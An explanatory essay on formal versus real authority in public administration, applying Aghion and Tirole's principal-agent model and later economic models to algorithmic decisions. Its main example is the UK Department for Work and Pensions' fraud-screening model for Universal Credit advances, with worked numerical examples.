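# Formal and real authority when government delegates decisions to algorithms

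## What formal and real authority mean in a public organisation

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and it can come from law, a contract or rank. Real authority is effective control over what gets decided, whoever holds that right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) develops a theory of the difference between the two. Aghion and Tirole begin with examples from companies, where shareholders have limited control over their board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever projects their divisions propose. They also note that a country's president effectively controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

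The gap between formal and real authority existed in government long before computers, but software now does part, and sometimes all, of the work of preparing a decision. A benefits agency may use a statistical model to pick out suspicious claims, and an immigration office may use one to approve straightforward visa applications. An official can then hold the legal right to decide, and sign the letter, while the outcome follows from a score or from a cut-off that someone elsewhere chose.

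### Authority as acceptance, control as knowledge

Aghion and Tirole start from the definition of authority given by Herbert Simon, an American political scientist. In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon (1946) wrote that a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets another person's decision guide his behaviour "irrespective of his own judgment as to the merits of that decision". Authority in this sense depends on what the subordinate does, so an organisation chart cannot establish who holds it. Simon's example is a line officer who follows the accounting department's rules on requisitions. In that area the officer is under the accountants' authority, although they are not the officer's superiors. Such arrangements are meant to place each decision with the people who have the relevant expertise. For example, a fireman's officers have already decided whether he should use a two-inch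 hose or an extinguisher.

Rank matters again when people disagree. Simon describes a city training officer who supervises police training but has no command over the police. If the police chief objects, the chief's view prevails and the training officer's expertise counts for little. Acceptance of authority also has limits. Simon's *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951) models the employment contract mathematically and examines, among other questions, what limits the parties would rationally place on an employer's authority. The worker lets the boss pick the task, but only from an "area of acceptance".

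Simon's test applies fairly directly to software. Suppose a caseworker, a front-line official who decides or prepares individual cases, reads a fraud score. If the caseworker weighs the score against the file and agrees with it, the decision still rests on the caseworker's own judgment. If the caseworker declines the claim because the score is high, regardless of what the file shows, the caseworker has accepted somebody else's authority, though the paperwork may look identical in both cases.

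The German sociologist Max Weber had earlier observed, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, that officials do not own the buildings, files or money they work with. The organisation supplies these things, and the officials account for their use. Yet people who are not technical specialists can control the bureaucratic machinery only to a very limited degree. In the long run, Weber argued, the trained permanent official is more likely to prevail than the cabinet minister, the official's "nominal superior", because the official has technical training and access to facts and documents that outsiders never see. In *Bureaucracy*, Weber calls the political master a "dilettante facing the expert", whether that master is a parliament, a monarch or an elected president.

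Weber also argued that being indispensable does not by itself confer power, since slave economies depended on slaves, who had none. Similarly, an agency that cannot process its claims without a computer has not lost control of them for that reason alone. Control depends on who knows enough to direct the work. Aghion and Tirole take this idea from Weber. In their account, a superior can always reverse a subordinate, but will hold back if the subordinate is much better informed and the two want roughly similar things. The superior then rubber-stamps a proposal without the information needed to judge it, and the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

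### One application, from Parliament to the score

A system in use in Britain shows how many parties can be involved in a single decision. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, and new claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the software that screens the requests. The software is a machine-learning model that has flagged suspicious requests since May 2022, according to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending.

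DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the steps. The model uses data from the claim as it arrives to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The employee sees no score and does not know that the model made the referral. The department also refers a control group of randomly chosen requests, so the employee can infer little from a referral alone.

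Suppose the model flags one request. Economists describe each link in the chain above it as a relation between a principal and an agent, who gathers information, proposes or decides on the principal's behalf. Parliament is the principal of the minister, here the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions. Parliament gave the minister the decision by statute, and this transfer of formal authority is delegation in the strict sense. The minister is in turn the principal of the department, and the department is the principal of the caseworker. At these lower links, formal authority stays with the minister, because the caseworker uses the minister's right to decide and has none of their own.

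People further down the chain have less right to command but know more about each case. The minister could order the department to switch the model off, but could not read 1.4 million requests. Parliament knows even less, and much of what it knows comes from the department it is checking. In December 2025 Peter Schofield, the department's top civil servant, wrote to the parliamentary committee that examines public spending (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025). He reported that staff had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, and that the department had no formal programme of random checks to measure exactly what share of advance requests is fraudulent.

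Weber counted official secrecy among the ways in which administrations protect their advantage in knowledge. There is some such secrecy here, as the department withholds the model's architecture, its datasets and the scale of its use from the transparency record, citing freedom-of-information law. Publishing these details could help fraudsters, but withholding them leaves outsiders relying on whatever the department agrees to show them. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, was able to discuss classified material in meetings with the department. According to the IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it closed the matter in August 2026, satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that the safeguards work.

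The last link, between caseworker and tool, fits the scheme least well. The tool does an agent's work for the caseworker by searching the data and flagging a case. But the caseworker did not choose the tool and cannot adjust it. The department built it in-house and is the principal for its design. A scoring model also has no career or stake in the result. Where its output differs from what a caseworker would want, the difference comes from its designers' choices about data and cut-offs. People outside the chain also supply some of the data. The legal scholars Jennifer Raso and Victoria Adelmant, in *Bureaucracy*, point out that monthly Universal Credit payments depend on wage data that employers send to the tax office, and that welfare staff cannot correct errors in it.

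### Four roles for an algorithm

The department could use the same fraud model in four ways. The table shows what each would mean for an advance request. Only the top row resembles what the department does with the requests it flags; the others are hypothetical.

| Role of the tool | What the tool does | What the caseworker does | Whose decision in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts cases | Sends risky requests for review | Decides the requests sent for review | Secretary of State |
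| Recommends | Shows "high risk: decline" beside the file | Decides with the advice on screen | Secretary of State |
| Decides unless an official intervenes | Issues a refusal that takes effect after two days | Can stop the refusal in that time | Secretary of State |
| Decides alone | Pays or refuses at once | Nothing | Secretary of State |

The right-hand column never changes because of section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, headed *Use of computers*. The section covers decisions that fall to the Secretary of State under a list of social security laws. An officer acting under the minister's authority may make such a decision, and so may a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible. Formal authority therefore stays the same under section 2, while real authority can move from a caseworker with a file to whoever set the cut-off. Other legal rules may restrict which role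 an agency can give its software.

*The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) places systems on a spectrum of government "through", "with" and "by" algorithms, according to how much agency people and machines each have. This is a reasonable approach, but placing a system on the spectrum requires a judgment about agency. It is easier to check when, if ever, an official looks at the case.

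Sorting is easy to underrate because it sounds like the mildest role. In its record, the department states that the model makes no automated decisions and that a human makes every payment decision. Yet it also compares the waiting time for flagged requests with the time for requests that are "approved automatically". Both statements can be true only if approving an unflagged request does not count as a decision. The department has made a similar distinction before. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, the department maintained that automation replaced only rules-based processing steps, while decisions remained with the Secretary of State. JUSTICE accepted this distinction less readily, and found that automation was in many cases leading to significant errors.

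Claimants see little difference, because the money arrives without any official having considered the request. One process can therefore combine two of the roles, making an automated decision for the people it clears and sorting the people it flags. Raso and Adelmant describe a Canadian tool that does this with tourist visa applications from Chinese and Indian citizens, approving the low-risk ones and leaving the rest to an official. Norway has fully automated child benefit. Software finds the eligible families in government databases and pays them, with no application form and no caseworker.

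Sorting also distributes burdens before anyone makes a decision. DWP found in its fairness assessment that in 2024–25 the British model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but caseworkers rejected flagged requests from the two groups at equivalent rates. Non-UK nationals with valid requests therefore went through review more often, and caseworkers could not undo that difference because it arose before the files reached them. The delay was small, a median of one extra day for requests that staff later approved, and the department judged the concern minimal but promised to retrain the model.

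### Measuring real authority

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the tool's recommendation. The override rate is the share in which the official departs from the recommendation. If every case ends in a yes or a no, the two rates add up to 100%, so either can be calculated from the other. Agencies can usually get both from their own records.

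Neither measure can tell an official who follows the tool from one who would have reached the same answer anyway. For that one needs causal influence: how far the decision changes when only the recommendation changes. For a benefit request,

influence = P(decline, when the tool advises declining) − P(decline, when the tool advises paying),

with the same files on both sides of the minus sign. Suppose officials decline 30% of a set of files marked "decline", and would decline 10% of those same files marked "pay". The influence is 20 percentage points. At zero the advice makes no difference on average, and at 100 the officials do whatever the screen tells them.

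Officials can agree with a tool far more often than it influences them. Suppose that officials working unaided would have matched the tool's recommendation in 900 of 1,000 cases, and that they match it in 950 when they see it. The net shift toward the tool is 50 cases, or 5% of the total, although the 95% agreement rate and 5% override rate could make it look as if officials nearly always defer to it.

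The 5% is a net figure, so some officials may have moved away from the tool while others moved toward it. With yes-or-no decisions, at most 100 cases could have moved toward the tool, because officials initially disagreed with it in only 100. If all 100 moved toward it, 50 others must have moved away. The number of changed decisions is therefore between 50 and 150. The net shift is small as a share of all 1,000 cases, but it is half of the 100 in which officials would have disagreed with the tool, and those are the cases where it matters who is in control.

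Nobody can watch the same official decide the same case fresh, once with the advice and once without. Researchers therefore usually hide the recommendation in a random half of cases, or randomly vary what it advises, and compare the results. Officials can be influenced by a recommendation and still control the decision. A caseworker who changes their mind because the score led them to a forged payslip is still exercising judgment by Simon's test. Cases where the recommendation is wrong better distinguish influence from lost control. If officials follow advice that the file in front of them plainly contradicts, they are showing automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output against other evidence.

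The British advances model's influence depends on where one measures it. Caseworkers see no score, so they have no recommendation to defer to, and the model should have close to no influence on them once they open a file, though any referral may make them suspicious. It has more influence on who gets reviewed. Without its flag, the 7,000 or so rejected requests would presumably have gone through, unless another fraud control had caught them. The random control group shows that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk, which measures its accuracy rather than either kind of influence. The department withholds the scale of the model's use, so there is no published total of flagged requests to compare with the 7,000 rejections, and outsiders cannot calculate an override rate.

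## Aghion and Tirole's model of who decides

Aghion and Tirole argue that people who have the right to reject a recommendation often accept it because learning enough to judge it takes effort. Override rates alone do not reveal this reason. Economists have since tested the model on laboratory subjects and procurement officers, and have written versions that include an AI, but the original has only two people and one decision. Below, the principal is a minister ("she", as in the paper) and the agent is a senior official in her department ("he").

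### Two people looking for a project

Suppose the department has a backlog of benefit claims and the official has to find a scheme for clearing it. There are at least three schemes, which the paper calls projects, and at first the minister and the official can't tell them apart. The schemes differ in what the minister would gain and in what the official would gain privately, such as lighter work, new skills or a better chance of promotion. If they do nothing, neither gains or loses anything. For each of them, at least one scheme is so bad that picking one at random would be worse than doing nothing.

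The minister gets B from her own favourite project and αB on average from the official's favourite. The official gets b from his own favourite and βb on average from the minister's. The numbers α and β, both above 0 and at most 1, measure congruence, or how much one party gains when the other gets their preferred option. In a simple case, only two projects are any good, and each person gets full value from one of them and nothing from the other. Then α and β both equal the probability that the two people have the same favourite.

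Finding out which project is which takes effort. The minister chooses an effort E, which is also the probability that she learns the payoffs of every project. Otherwise she learns nothing. The official's effort e, his initiative, works the same way. Effort lowers her payoff by g_P(E) and his by g_A(e), and each additional unit of effort lowers it by more than the last.

The minister first decides who will hold formal authority. The minister and the official then investigate privately. Whoever lacks authority reports as much as they choose to, and whoever has it picks a project or does nothing. The official's salary is fixed because Aghion and Tirole assume that he cannot bear any risk to his income. They add that a fixed salary also follows if nobody can write the minister's gain into a contract, a condition that fits a government department rather well.

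### Why an uninformed minister signs

Suppose the minister keeps formal authority. If she learns the payoffs, she picks her own favourite and has no need of the official's advice. If she learns nothing and he has learned something, he recommends his favourite. She may be unable to tell whether it is also hers, but she knows that it is worth αB to her on average, which beats both doing nothing and picking at random. So she approves it. If neither has learned anything, nothing happens. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

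her payoff = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

his payoff = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

In this model, a minister who rubber-stamps decisions is doing the best she can with what she knows, and need not be lazy or weak. The official has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

The result depends on the assumption that the official's preferred option never harms the minister. Aghion and Tirole concede in a footnote that the result changes if one of the serious candidates would leave her worse off than doing nothing. An uninformed minister can then refuse to sign until the official shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. Impact assessments serve roughly this purpose, but they work only if she can check the evidence he gives her.

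### What delegation gains and loses

When she delegates, an official who has learned the payoffs picks his favourite option, and she cannot stop him. If only she has learned them, she suggests her favourite and he adopts it.

her payoff = eαB + (1 − e)EB − g_P(E)

his payoff = eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g_A(e)

Each person raises their effort until the last bit costs as much as it brings in. Writing g′ for the cost of that last bit, the first-order conditions are:

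| | Minister's effort | Official's effort |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps authority | (1 − αe)B = g_P′(E) | (1 − E)b = g_A′(e) |
| She delegates | (1 − e)B = g_P′(E) | (1 − βE)b = g_A′(e) |

While she keeps authority, the official's findings count only when she has learned nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. The more she investigates, the less reason he has to. Once he holds authority, his findings always count, and by making them he gives up only the βb he might have got from her suggestion. His incentive to investigate is then proportional to 1 − βE, which is larger than 1 − E whenever β is below 1, so delegation makes him work harder. She works less, because her findings now matter only when he has none.

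The principal loses control when she delegates. With both efforts held fixed, her payoff is Ee(1 − α)B lower than if she had kept authority. The right to decide is worth something to her only when she and the agent both know the facts and disagree. If either is ignorant, the same project goes ahead whoever holds the right.

This model differs from the more familiar theory of monitoring, in which more checking always improves behaviour. Aghion and Tirole point out that monitoring models concern acts such as tax evasion and embezzlement, where everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong. In their model, nobody knows the right answer at the start, and checking discourages the person who might have found it. Public offices do both kinds of work, so if the model is right, a minister who supervises her policy team the way she supervises expenses claims will get fewer ideas from it.

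Delegation can also reduce the official's effort if he already has a scheme that suits him but harms her, and that he can adopt without investigating anything. Aghion and Tirole propose that she rule out this scheme in advance or, if its effects become known only later, keep the right to veto it.

When effort is not at issue, which decisions the principal should delegate depends on how much each side cares about getting its way, which is B(1 − α) for her and b(1 − β) for the official. She should give up decisions that matter a lot to him, provided they matter little to her or she can trust him with them. Once incentives are considered, she should also keep decisions she already knows well from experience, because his initiative would add little. If her own chance of knowing the answer is greater than α, she would prefer that an independent official learned nothing and took her suggestion.

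### A worked example

Let B = b = 1 and α = β = 0.5, so the two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. Let effort cost her E² and him 0.625e². These quadratic costs simplify the paper's assumptions, under which the marginal cost of effort becomes infinite as the chance of success nears certainty. The simplification does no harm here because the solutions lie well short of certainty.

If the minister keeps authority, the conditions become 1 − 0.5e = 2E and 1 − E = 1.25e, which give E = 0.375 and e = 0.5. She picks the project herself 37.5% of the time, the official effectively picks it 31.25% of the time, and in the remaining 31.25% neither knows enough to act. The official therefore effectively makes about 45% of the decisions taken, although the minister signs all of them.

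If the minister delegates, the conditions are 1 − e = 2E and 1 − 0.5E = 1.25e, which give E = 0.125 and e = 0.75. Her payoff is 0.3906 whether or not she delegates. If both efforts had stayed the same, delegation would have lowered her payoff by 0.094. The official's extra effort and the minister's reduced effort exactly offset that loss. The tie depends on the numbers chosen, but it shows that a minister can lose nearly all control over a decision and be no worse off.

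Now double her cost of effort to 2E², perhaps because she has taken on other work.

| | Keeps authority, cost E² | Delegates, cost E² | Keeps authority, cost 2E² | Delegates, cost 2E² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister's effort E | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| Official's effort e | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.778 |
| Chance that a project goes ahead | 69% | 78% | 72% | 79% |
| Official's share of decisions taken | 45% | 96% | 77% | 98% |
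| Minister's payoff | 0.3906 | 0.3906 | 0.389 | 0.395 |
| Official's payoff | 0.344 | 0.414 | 0.361 | 0.406 |

When she keeps authority, the official's share rises from 45% to about 77%, although nobody's legal powers change. Her payoff falls to 0.389 rather than 0.320 because he works harder once he knows that she will seldom have time to interfere. At the higher cost, she would do slightly better to delegate outright.

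An outsider could easily misread these figures. A minister who signs whatever the department sends up has lost control of the decisions, but whether she is worse served depends on how hard the department works and how closely its goals match hers.

### What gives a subordinate real authority

Aghion and Tirole analyze overload more fully than any other factor, and the example already covers it. Suppose the minister supervises two identical offices and her cost is the square of her total effort. The equations are then the same as with one office and a cost of 2E². Taking on the second office raises each official's share from 45% to 77%.

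The paper also shows that the best size for an organisation is always one at which the superior is overloaded, meaning that one more subordinate would be a net loss if everybody's behaviour stayed the same. The overload works as a credible promise not to interfere, whereas nobody would believe a superior who simply promised to work less. The argument is clever but probably too flattering as an account of government. A Secretary of State answers for many benefit advances because many people ask for them, and it would be odd to see the number as a way to encourage initiative.

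Urgency has a similar effect. Here the superior starts to investigate only once a proposal arrives, and checking it delays the project. She stops when she expects to gain less from another day of checking than she would lose from the delay. The shorter the project's useful life, the sooner she stops, and if she trusts the official enough, she approves it without checking. A department that needs an answer before a payment run or a parliamentary deadline can expect a cursory reading. Aghion and Tirole note that an official whose proposal suits him better than the minister has some reason to submit it late. But a minister who understands this will look hardest at late proposals.

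Lenient rules are among the factors in the paper's summary but have no model of their own. The closest passages cover rules that make it harder for superiors to intervene, such as requiring them all to agree first. A public equivalent would be a licensing board whose rulings a minister can overturn only with a second minister's consent. Strict rules about what the subordinate may propose instead raise α, because they leave him only schemes that the minister finds acceptable.

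Reputation matters when the same superior deals with many subordinates. She may benefit from being known to overrule them only on important matters, even though in any single case she would gain by overruling whenever she knew better. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this restraint, which requires patience, from rubber-stamping, because the superior knows the facts and still lets the subordinate have his way. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) studies a long-lived principal who faces a series of short-lived agents. It finds that when the agent's bias is small, the best arrangement is typically a threshold, like a spending limit below which he decides freely. In a ministry, the superior is usually the one who leaves, while Weber's permanent official stays. A new minister may feel little obligation to honour her predecessor's restraint.

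Better performance measurement also shifts real authority to the official. Suppose he receives a bonus w whenever the minister gets her full gain. He then has more reason to find a good project. She has less reason to check, both because he is working harder and because her own stake has shrunk to B − w. The paper's example is General Electric in the 1980s, where the head office let managers run mature businesses themselves under budget-based bonuses but involved itself closely in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. Similarly, a minister can more safely leave alone an office that pays claims, where she can count the days each one takes, than a team that writes policy. Civil servants seldom get bonuses large enough to have this effect, so the incentive would have to come from prospects of promotion.

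When a subordinate has several superiors, who decides depends partly on what the superiors want. If they share a goal and split the gain, each is tempted to leave the checking to the others. With quadratic checking costs, total oversight falls and the subordinate gains. If costs start low and rise very steeply, many light checks can add up to more oversight than a single thorough one. Superiors with different goals, such as two ministries or the two chambers of Congress, may veto more and may investigate for themselves because they distrust each other's word, or the subordinate may play them off against each other. A department that answers to its own minister, the finance ministry and a parliamentary committee could therefore be more tightly overseen or freer to decide, and the model alone does not determine which.

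Real authority is therefore hard to measure. One of Aghion and Tirole's suggestions is to count how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they warn that subordinates censor themselves. An official who knows that the minister hates a scheme won't propose it. If a minister never overrules her department, the department may have real authority, or it may have learned to send her only proposals she already likes.

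### Delegation that a minister can revoke at a cost

Real arrangements often lie between keeping a decision and giving it away. Aghion and Tirole consider an agent who can act without prior approval and a principal who can stop him at a cost. Suppose the agent has started a project that is worth nothing to the principal, and reversing it would cost her 1. She lets it continue if her favourite project would bring her only 0.5, and intervenes if it would bring her 1.5. The agent keeps most of his reason to take initiative, and the principal is protected against expensive mistakes.

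Aghion and Tirole give the public example of a president, who holds delegated powers that the legislature can take back only through impeachment. A regulator set up by statute is in a similar position, since the government would need new legislation to take back the regulator's powers. Another intermediate arrangement is to give the decision to someone whose aims lie between those of the two parties. For example, a minister might put an independent board in charge of closing local offices because she and the staff both trust the board more than they trust each other.

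### What the official tells the minister

So far the official has only recommended projects. Suppose he also has background knowledge, such as which schemes are worth considering, that would make the minister's own investigation easier. Sharing it with her raises E. Whether that helps him depends on who holds the right to decide.

If she holds formal authority and becomes informed, he gains βb because she chooses her favourite, but he loses the eb he would have expected from getting his own way. He therefore briefs her only if β is greater than e. In the example with cost E², both are 0.5 and he is indifferent to making her slightly better informed. With the doubled cost, e is 0.667 and he keeps quiet. A briefing that brought her cost back down from 2E² to E² would cut his payoff from 0.361 to 0.344. The overloaded minister therefore gets no good briefing, although she needs one most.

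An independent official has no such worry, because she cannot use the knowledge against him. He also gains from sharing it, since she may come up with something useful when he finds nothing. In the example, the same briefing would raise his payoff from 0.406 to 0.414. When congruence is low, the official is therefore more willing to communicate under delegation. The opposite can hold when the two sides want similar things and a briefing takes work to prepare, because an independent official who is almost sure of finding the answer himself may not bother to write one.

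### Listening to a biased expert

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the official has to work to learn anything. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, asks what a principal should do when the agent is already better informed but wants something different. She can ask for his advice and decide for herself, or she can let him decide. Dessein concludes that she should let him decide as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

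For example, a programme needs between nothing and £100 million, with every amount equally likely. The official knows the figure but always wants £10 million more. If the minister asked for the exact number and believed him, he would add £10 million. She knows this, so she can't trust an exact number. Dessein builds on an older model by Crawford and Sobel, in which only vague statements are credible. Here the most the official can credibly convey is whether the need is below or above £30 million, after which the minister grants £15 million or £65 million. If the need is exactly £30 million, he wants £40 million, which is halfway between the two grants, so he has no reason to prefer one message to the other.

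If the minister and the official both dislike errors in proportion to their square, her typical (root-mean-square) error is about £17.6 million when she listens to his advice and decides herself. If she delegates, the error is always £10 million, and if she decides without advice, it is about £29 million. Foerster and Habermacher (2025), in *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets*, confirm that in this standard version the minister does better to delegate whenever the official's advice contains any information. Once his bias reaches £25 million, his advice contains no information, and from about £29 million she does better to guess than to let him choose.

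Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This counts against governments' habit of requiring a final signature on decisions. Presumably an official who needs that signature shapes his proposals to get it, so they reflect less of what he knows.

However, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, list conditions under which listening to the official may do as well as delegating, or better: the minister does not know the size or direction of the official's bias, the official is only partly informed, the minister knows something he does not, or officials dislike lying. Several of these conditions sound typical of a government department, which weakens the case for delegating. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (2019) adds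 an official who chooses what to find out. If he will make the decision, he studies only what matters to him. If he has to persuade the minister, he may have to learn things that are useful to her as well, so asking for advice can be better than delegating. In a related model by Deimen and Szalay, the uninformed side takes the informed side's advice at face value, so the informed side gets its way regardless of who holds formal authority, and listening and delegating lead to the same outcome.

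### Rights that a superior can take back

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a minister who delegates a decision cannot take it back. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, reject this premise. They argue that inside an organisation the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority sits only at the top. A subordinate's apparent right to decide is therefore a promise by the boss not to interfere, which no court will enforce. The promise holds only while the boss has more to lose by breaking it than by keeping it.

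Suppose that letting the official have his way would leave the minister worse off by 1 today, and that his continued initiative is worth 0.2 to her in every later decision. If there is a 90% chance each time that she will still be in office for the next decision, she can expect to make nine more. His future initiative is then worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and she keeps her word. At 80% she can expect to make four more, so his initiative is worth 0.8, and she overrules him. A rumour of a reshuffle could therefore end the arrangement by lowering her expected chance of staying in office.

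Knowing less about individual cases can also help the minister keep her promise not to intervene. The more she sees of each case before the decision takes effect, the more often she will notice that she would have preferred a different one, and the more tempted she will be to step in. An information system that shows her every pending decision might therefore undo the delegation in practice, even if nobody has formally withdrawn it.

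This describes the lower levels of delegation in the British benefits system better than Aghion and Tirole's original model does. Caseworkers only borrow the minister's right to decide, so any independence they have rests on habit and management policy. The original model fits the relationship between Parliament and the minister better, because a statute transfers the right to decide and Parliament would have to legislate to reverse it.

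### Assumptions that fit government badly

The model's assumption that doing nothing is harmless is probably its worst fit with government decisions. In the worked example, nobody acts 31% of the time, and both people then get a payoff of zero. A benefits office cannot leave three in ten claims unanswered, and a claimant who hears nothing is certainly harmed. An official who has learned nothing must still say yes or no, so any available recommendation or default has more influence than it does in the model.

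Aghion and Tirole also say their model is meant for non-routine decisions, since neither side knows at the start what any project is worth. Choosing a scheme to clear a backlog is a decision of this kind. Deciding routine claims under a settled rule is much closer to the situation in the monitoring models they set aside, where checking improves the work. We would therefore learn little about caseworkers from a finding that supervision stifles initiative among policy advisers.

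In the model, people are either fully informed or know nothing, whereas ministers mostly have partial knowledge. A partly informed minister may overrule a good proposal with some confidence, a mistake that cannot happen in the model. She is also less free to transfer formal authority than in the model, because legislation often fixes who decides.

The model leaves out the people affected by the decisions. Its measure of an arrangement is the principal's payoff. A minister and an official who agree perfectly, with α and β both equal to 1, would have no conflict over who decides, even if they agreed to reject valid claims. Their congruence benefits the public only if the minister wants what the public needs, and the model does not include that condition.

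When software does part of the agent's job, it is harder to tell who might lose initiative. An official may stop gathering information because he expects the minister to overrule him, but a fraud model runs the same calculation whether or not anybody will act on the result. Any loss of initiative therefore has to come from the people who build the model or work alongside it.

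## Models in which an algorithm holds or shares the decision

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the more a minister investigates for herself, the less initiative her official shows. Software that investigates on her behalf can discourage him in the same way. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt the model to study this possibility. They ask whether the minister should give the final say to the official or to the AI, and whether she should always want the best possible AI.

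### An official with an AI behind him

The schemes and their payoffs are the same as before, but an AI now investigates instead of the minister. It costs nothing to run, and with probability E, which everybody knows, it learns every scheme's payoffs and picks out the minister's favourite. The official still learns the payoffs with probability e, at a personal cost of g(e). The minister first assigns the final say, and the official then decides how hard to work. Whichever of the two lacks the final say reports to the other, and nobody can fake a finding.

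If the official has the final say:

her payoff = eαB + (1 − e)EB

his payoff = eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

If the AI has it:

her payoff = EB + (1 − E)eαB

his payoff = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

His first-order conditions are g′(e) = (1 − βE)b when he has the final say and g′(e) = (1 − E)b when the AI has it. In both cases he works less as E rises, just as he did when the minister investigated more. Even with the final say, he has less reason to work because he can fall back on the AI's suggestion if he finds nothing. Athey and colleagues compare this danger to a driver falling asleep at the wheel.

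The official's effort is e_H when he has the final say and e_AI when the AI has it. The minister does at least as well with the AI in charge when e_AI(1 − E)α ≥ e_H(α − E). This holds whenever E ≥ α, because even an official who always found his favourite would then bring her no more than the AI does alone.

For a worked example, let B = 1, b = 0.8, α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and g(e) = e²/2. The official's favourite gives the minister 80% of what her own would, while hers gives him only half of what his would. The marginal cost of effort is simply e, so he chooses 0.8 − 0.4E with the final say and 0.8 − 0.8E without it. Putting these into her payoffs gives:

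official has the final say: 0.64 − 0.12E + 0.4E²

AI has the final say: 0.64 − 0.28E + 0.64E²

| AI's reliability E | Official's effort, own final say | Official's effort, AI's final say | Minister's payoff, official's final say | Minister's payoff, AI's final say | AI's share of decisions taken, official's final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.632 | 0.610 | 7% |
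| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.712 | 0.702 | 32% |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.752 | 0.758 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.856 | 0.906 | 53% |

The minister should leave the final say with the official until E reaches two-thirds and then give it to the AI. (The working paper prints a shortcut for cost functions of this kind that would put the AI in charge at every level of E. It turns the ratio of the two efforts upside down, so it does not follow from the first-order conditions.)

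An AI with E below 0.3 leaves her worse off than no AI at all, even if the official keeps the final say. Starting from E = 0, each extra percentage point of reliability helps directly only in the 20% of cases where the official finds nothing, so she gains 0.2 points. But it also lowers his chance of success by 0.4 points, and since each of those points is worth 0.8 to her, she loses 0.32. The harm depends on the official being keen. If b were 0.7, he would find less on his own, and any improvement in the AI would help her as long as he kept the final say.

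The last column shows real authority shifting to the AI while the official keeps formal authority. He has the right to decide in every row and nobody has ordered him to defer, yet the AI settles 7% of the decisions taken when E is 0.2 and 53% when E is 0.9. As E rises, he looks into fewer cases, and he takes the AI's suggestion where he has found nothing.

Formally giving the AI the final say affects the official much more than the minister. At E = 0.7, it raises the minister's payoff by less than 1% but lowers the official's from 0.415 to 0.309. The AI's share of decisions rises from 39% to 91%.

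The official in this model chooses to do less, but an official might also have too much to monitor. In his slides *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2017) earlier sketched a case in which human judgment gets worse as one person monitors more situations. Beyond some point, the machine has what Gans calls "real machine authority".

### Four kinds of AI

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems by who should have the final say and whether the principal gains from improving the AI.

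| Type | Who has the final say | What the minister wants from the AI | When it suits her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI | The best available | The AI is nearly perfect |
| Augmentation | Official | The best available | The AI is fairly weak, the official's goals are close to hers and his effort hardly reacts to it |
| Unreliable | AI | Less reliability than is possible | The AI is fairly strong, the official's goals are far from hers and his effort reacts sharply |
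| Antagonistic | Official | Suggestions the official dislikes | The AI is fairly weak, the official's goals are close to hers and his effort reacts sharply |

In the worked example, an AI with E = 0.9 is the replacement type and one with E = 0.6 is the augmentation type. The unreliable type never appears. With quadratic costs, the minister's payoff falls and then rises as E grows, whoever has the final say, so she does best with either the best AI available or none. She would choose an AI in between only under a different cost function.

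The antagonistic type does appear when the AI is weak. At E = 0.2, if half of the AI's suggestions are now schemes worth 0.5 to the minister and nothing to the official, the official can no longer count on a decent fallback, so his effort rises from 0.72 to 0.76. The minister's payoff rises from 0.632 to 0.644, slightly more than she gets with no AI. At E = 0.6, the same bias cuts her payoff from 0.712 to 0.688 because she loses too many good suggestions.

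A benefits agency would probably struggle to defend making an algorithm's suggestions worse on purpose, because whenever the official found nothing, the claimant's case would be decided by the worsened suggestion. Hiding the output, as with the British advances model, is a more defensible way to keep officials alert.

### Whose goals the AI pursues

The minister does not lose control as the AI's share of decisions grows in the example. The AI always picks her favourite, so she in effect regains from the official every decision the AI settles. If the AI served somebody else, the same 32% of decisions would go to them. Much of the argument therefore depends on the assumption that the AI shares her goals.

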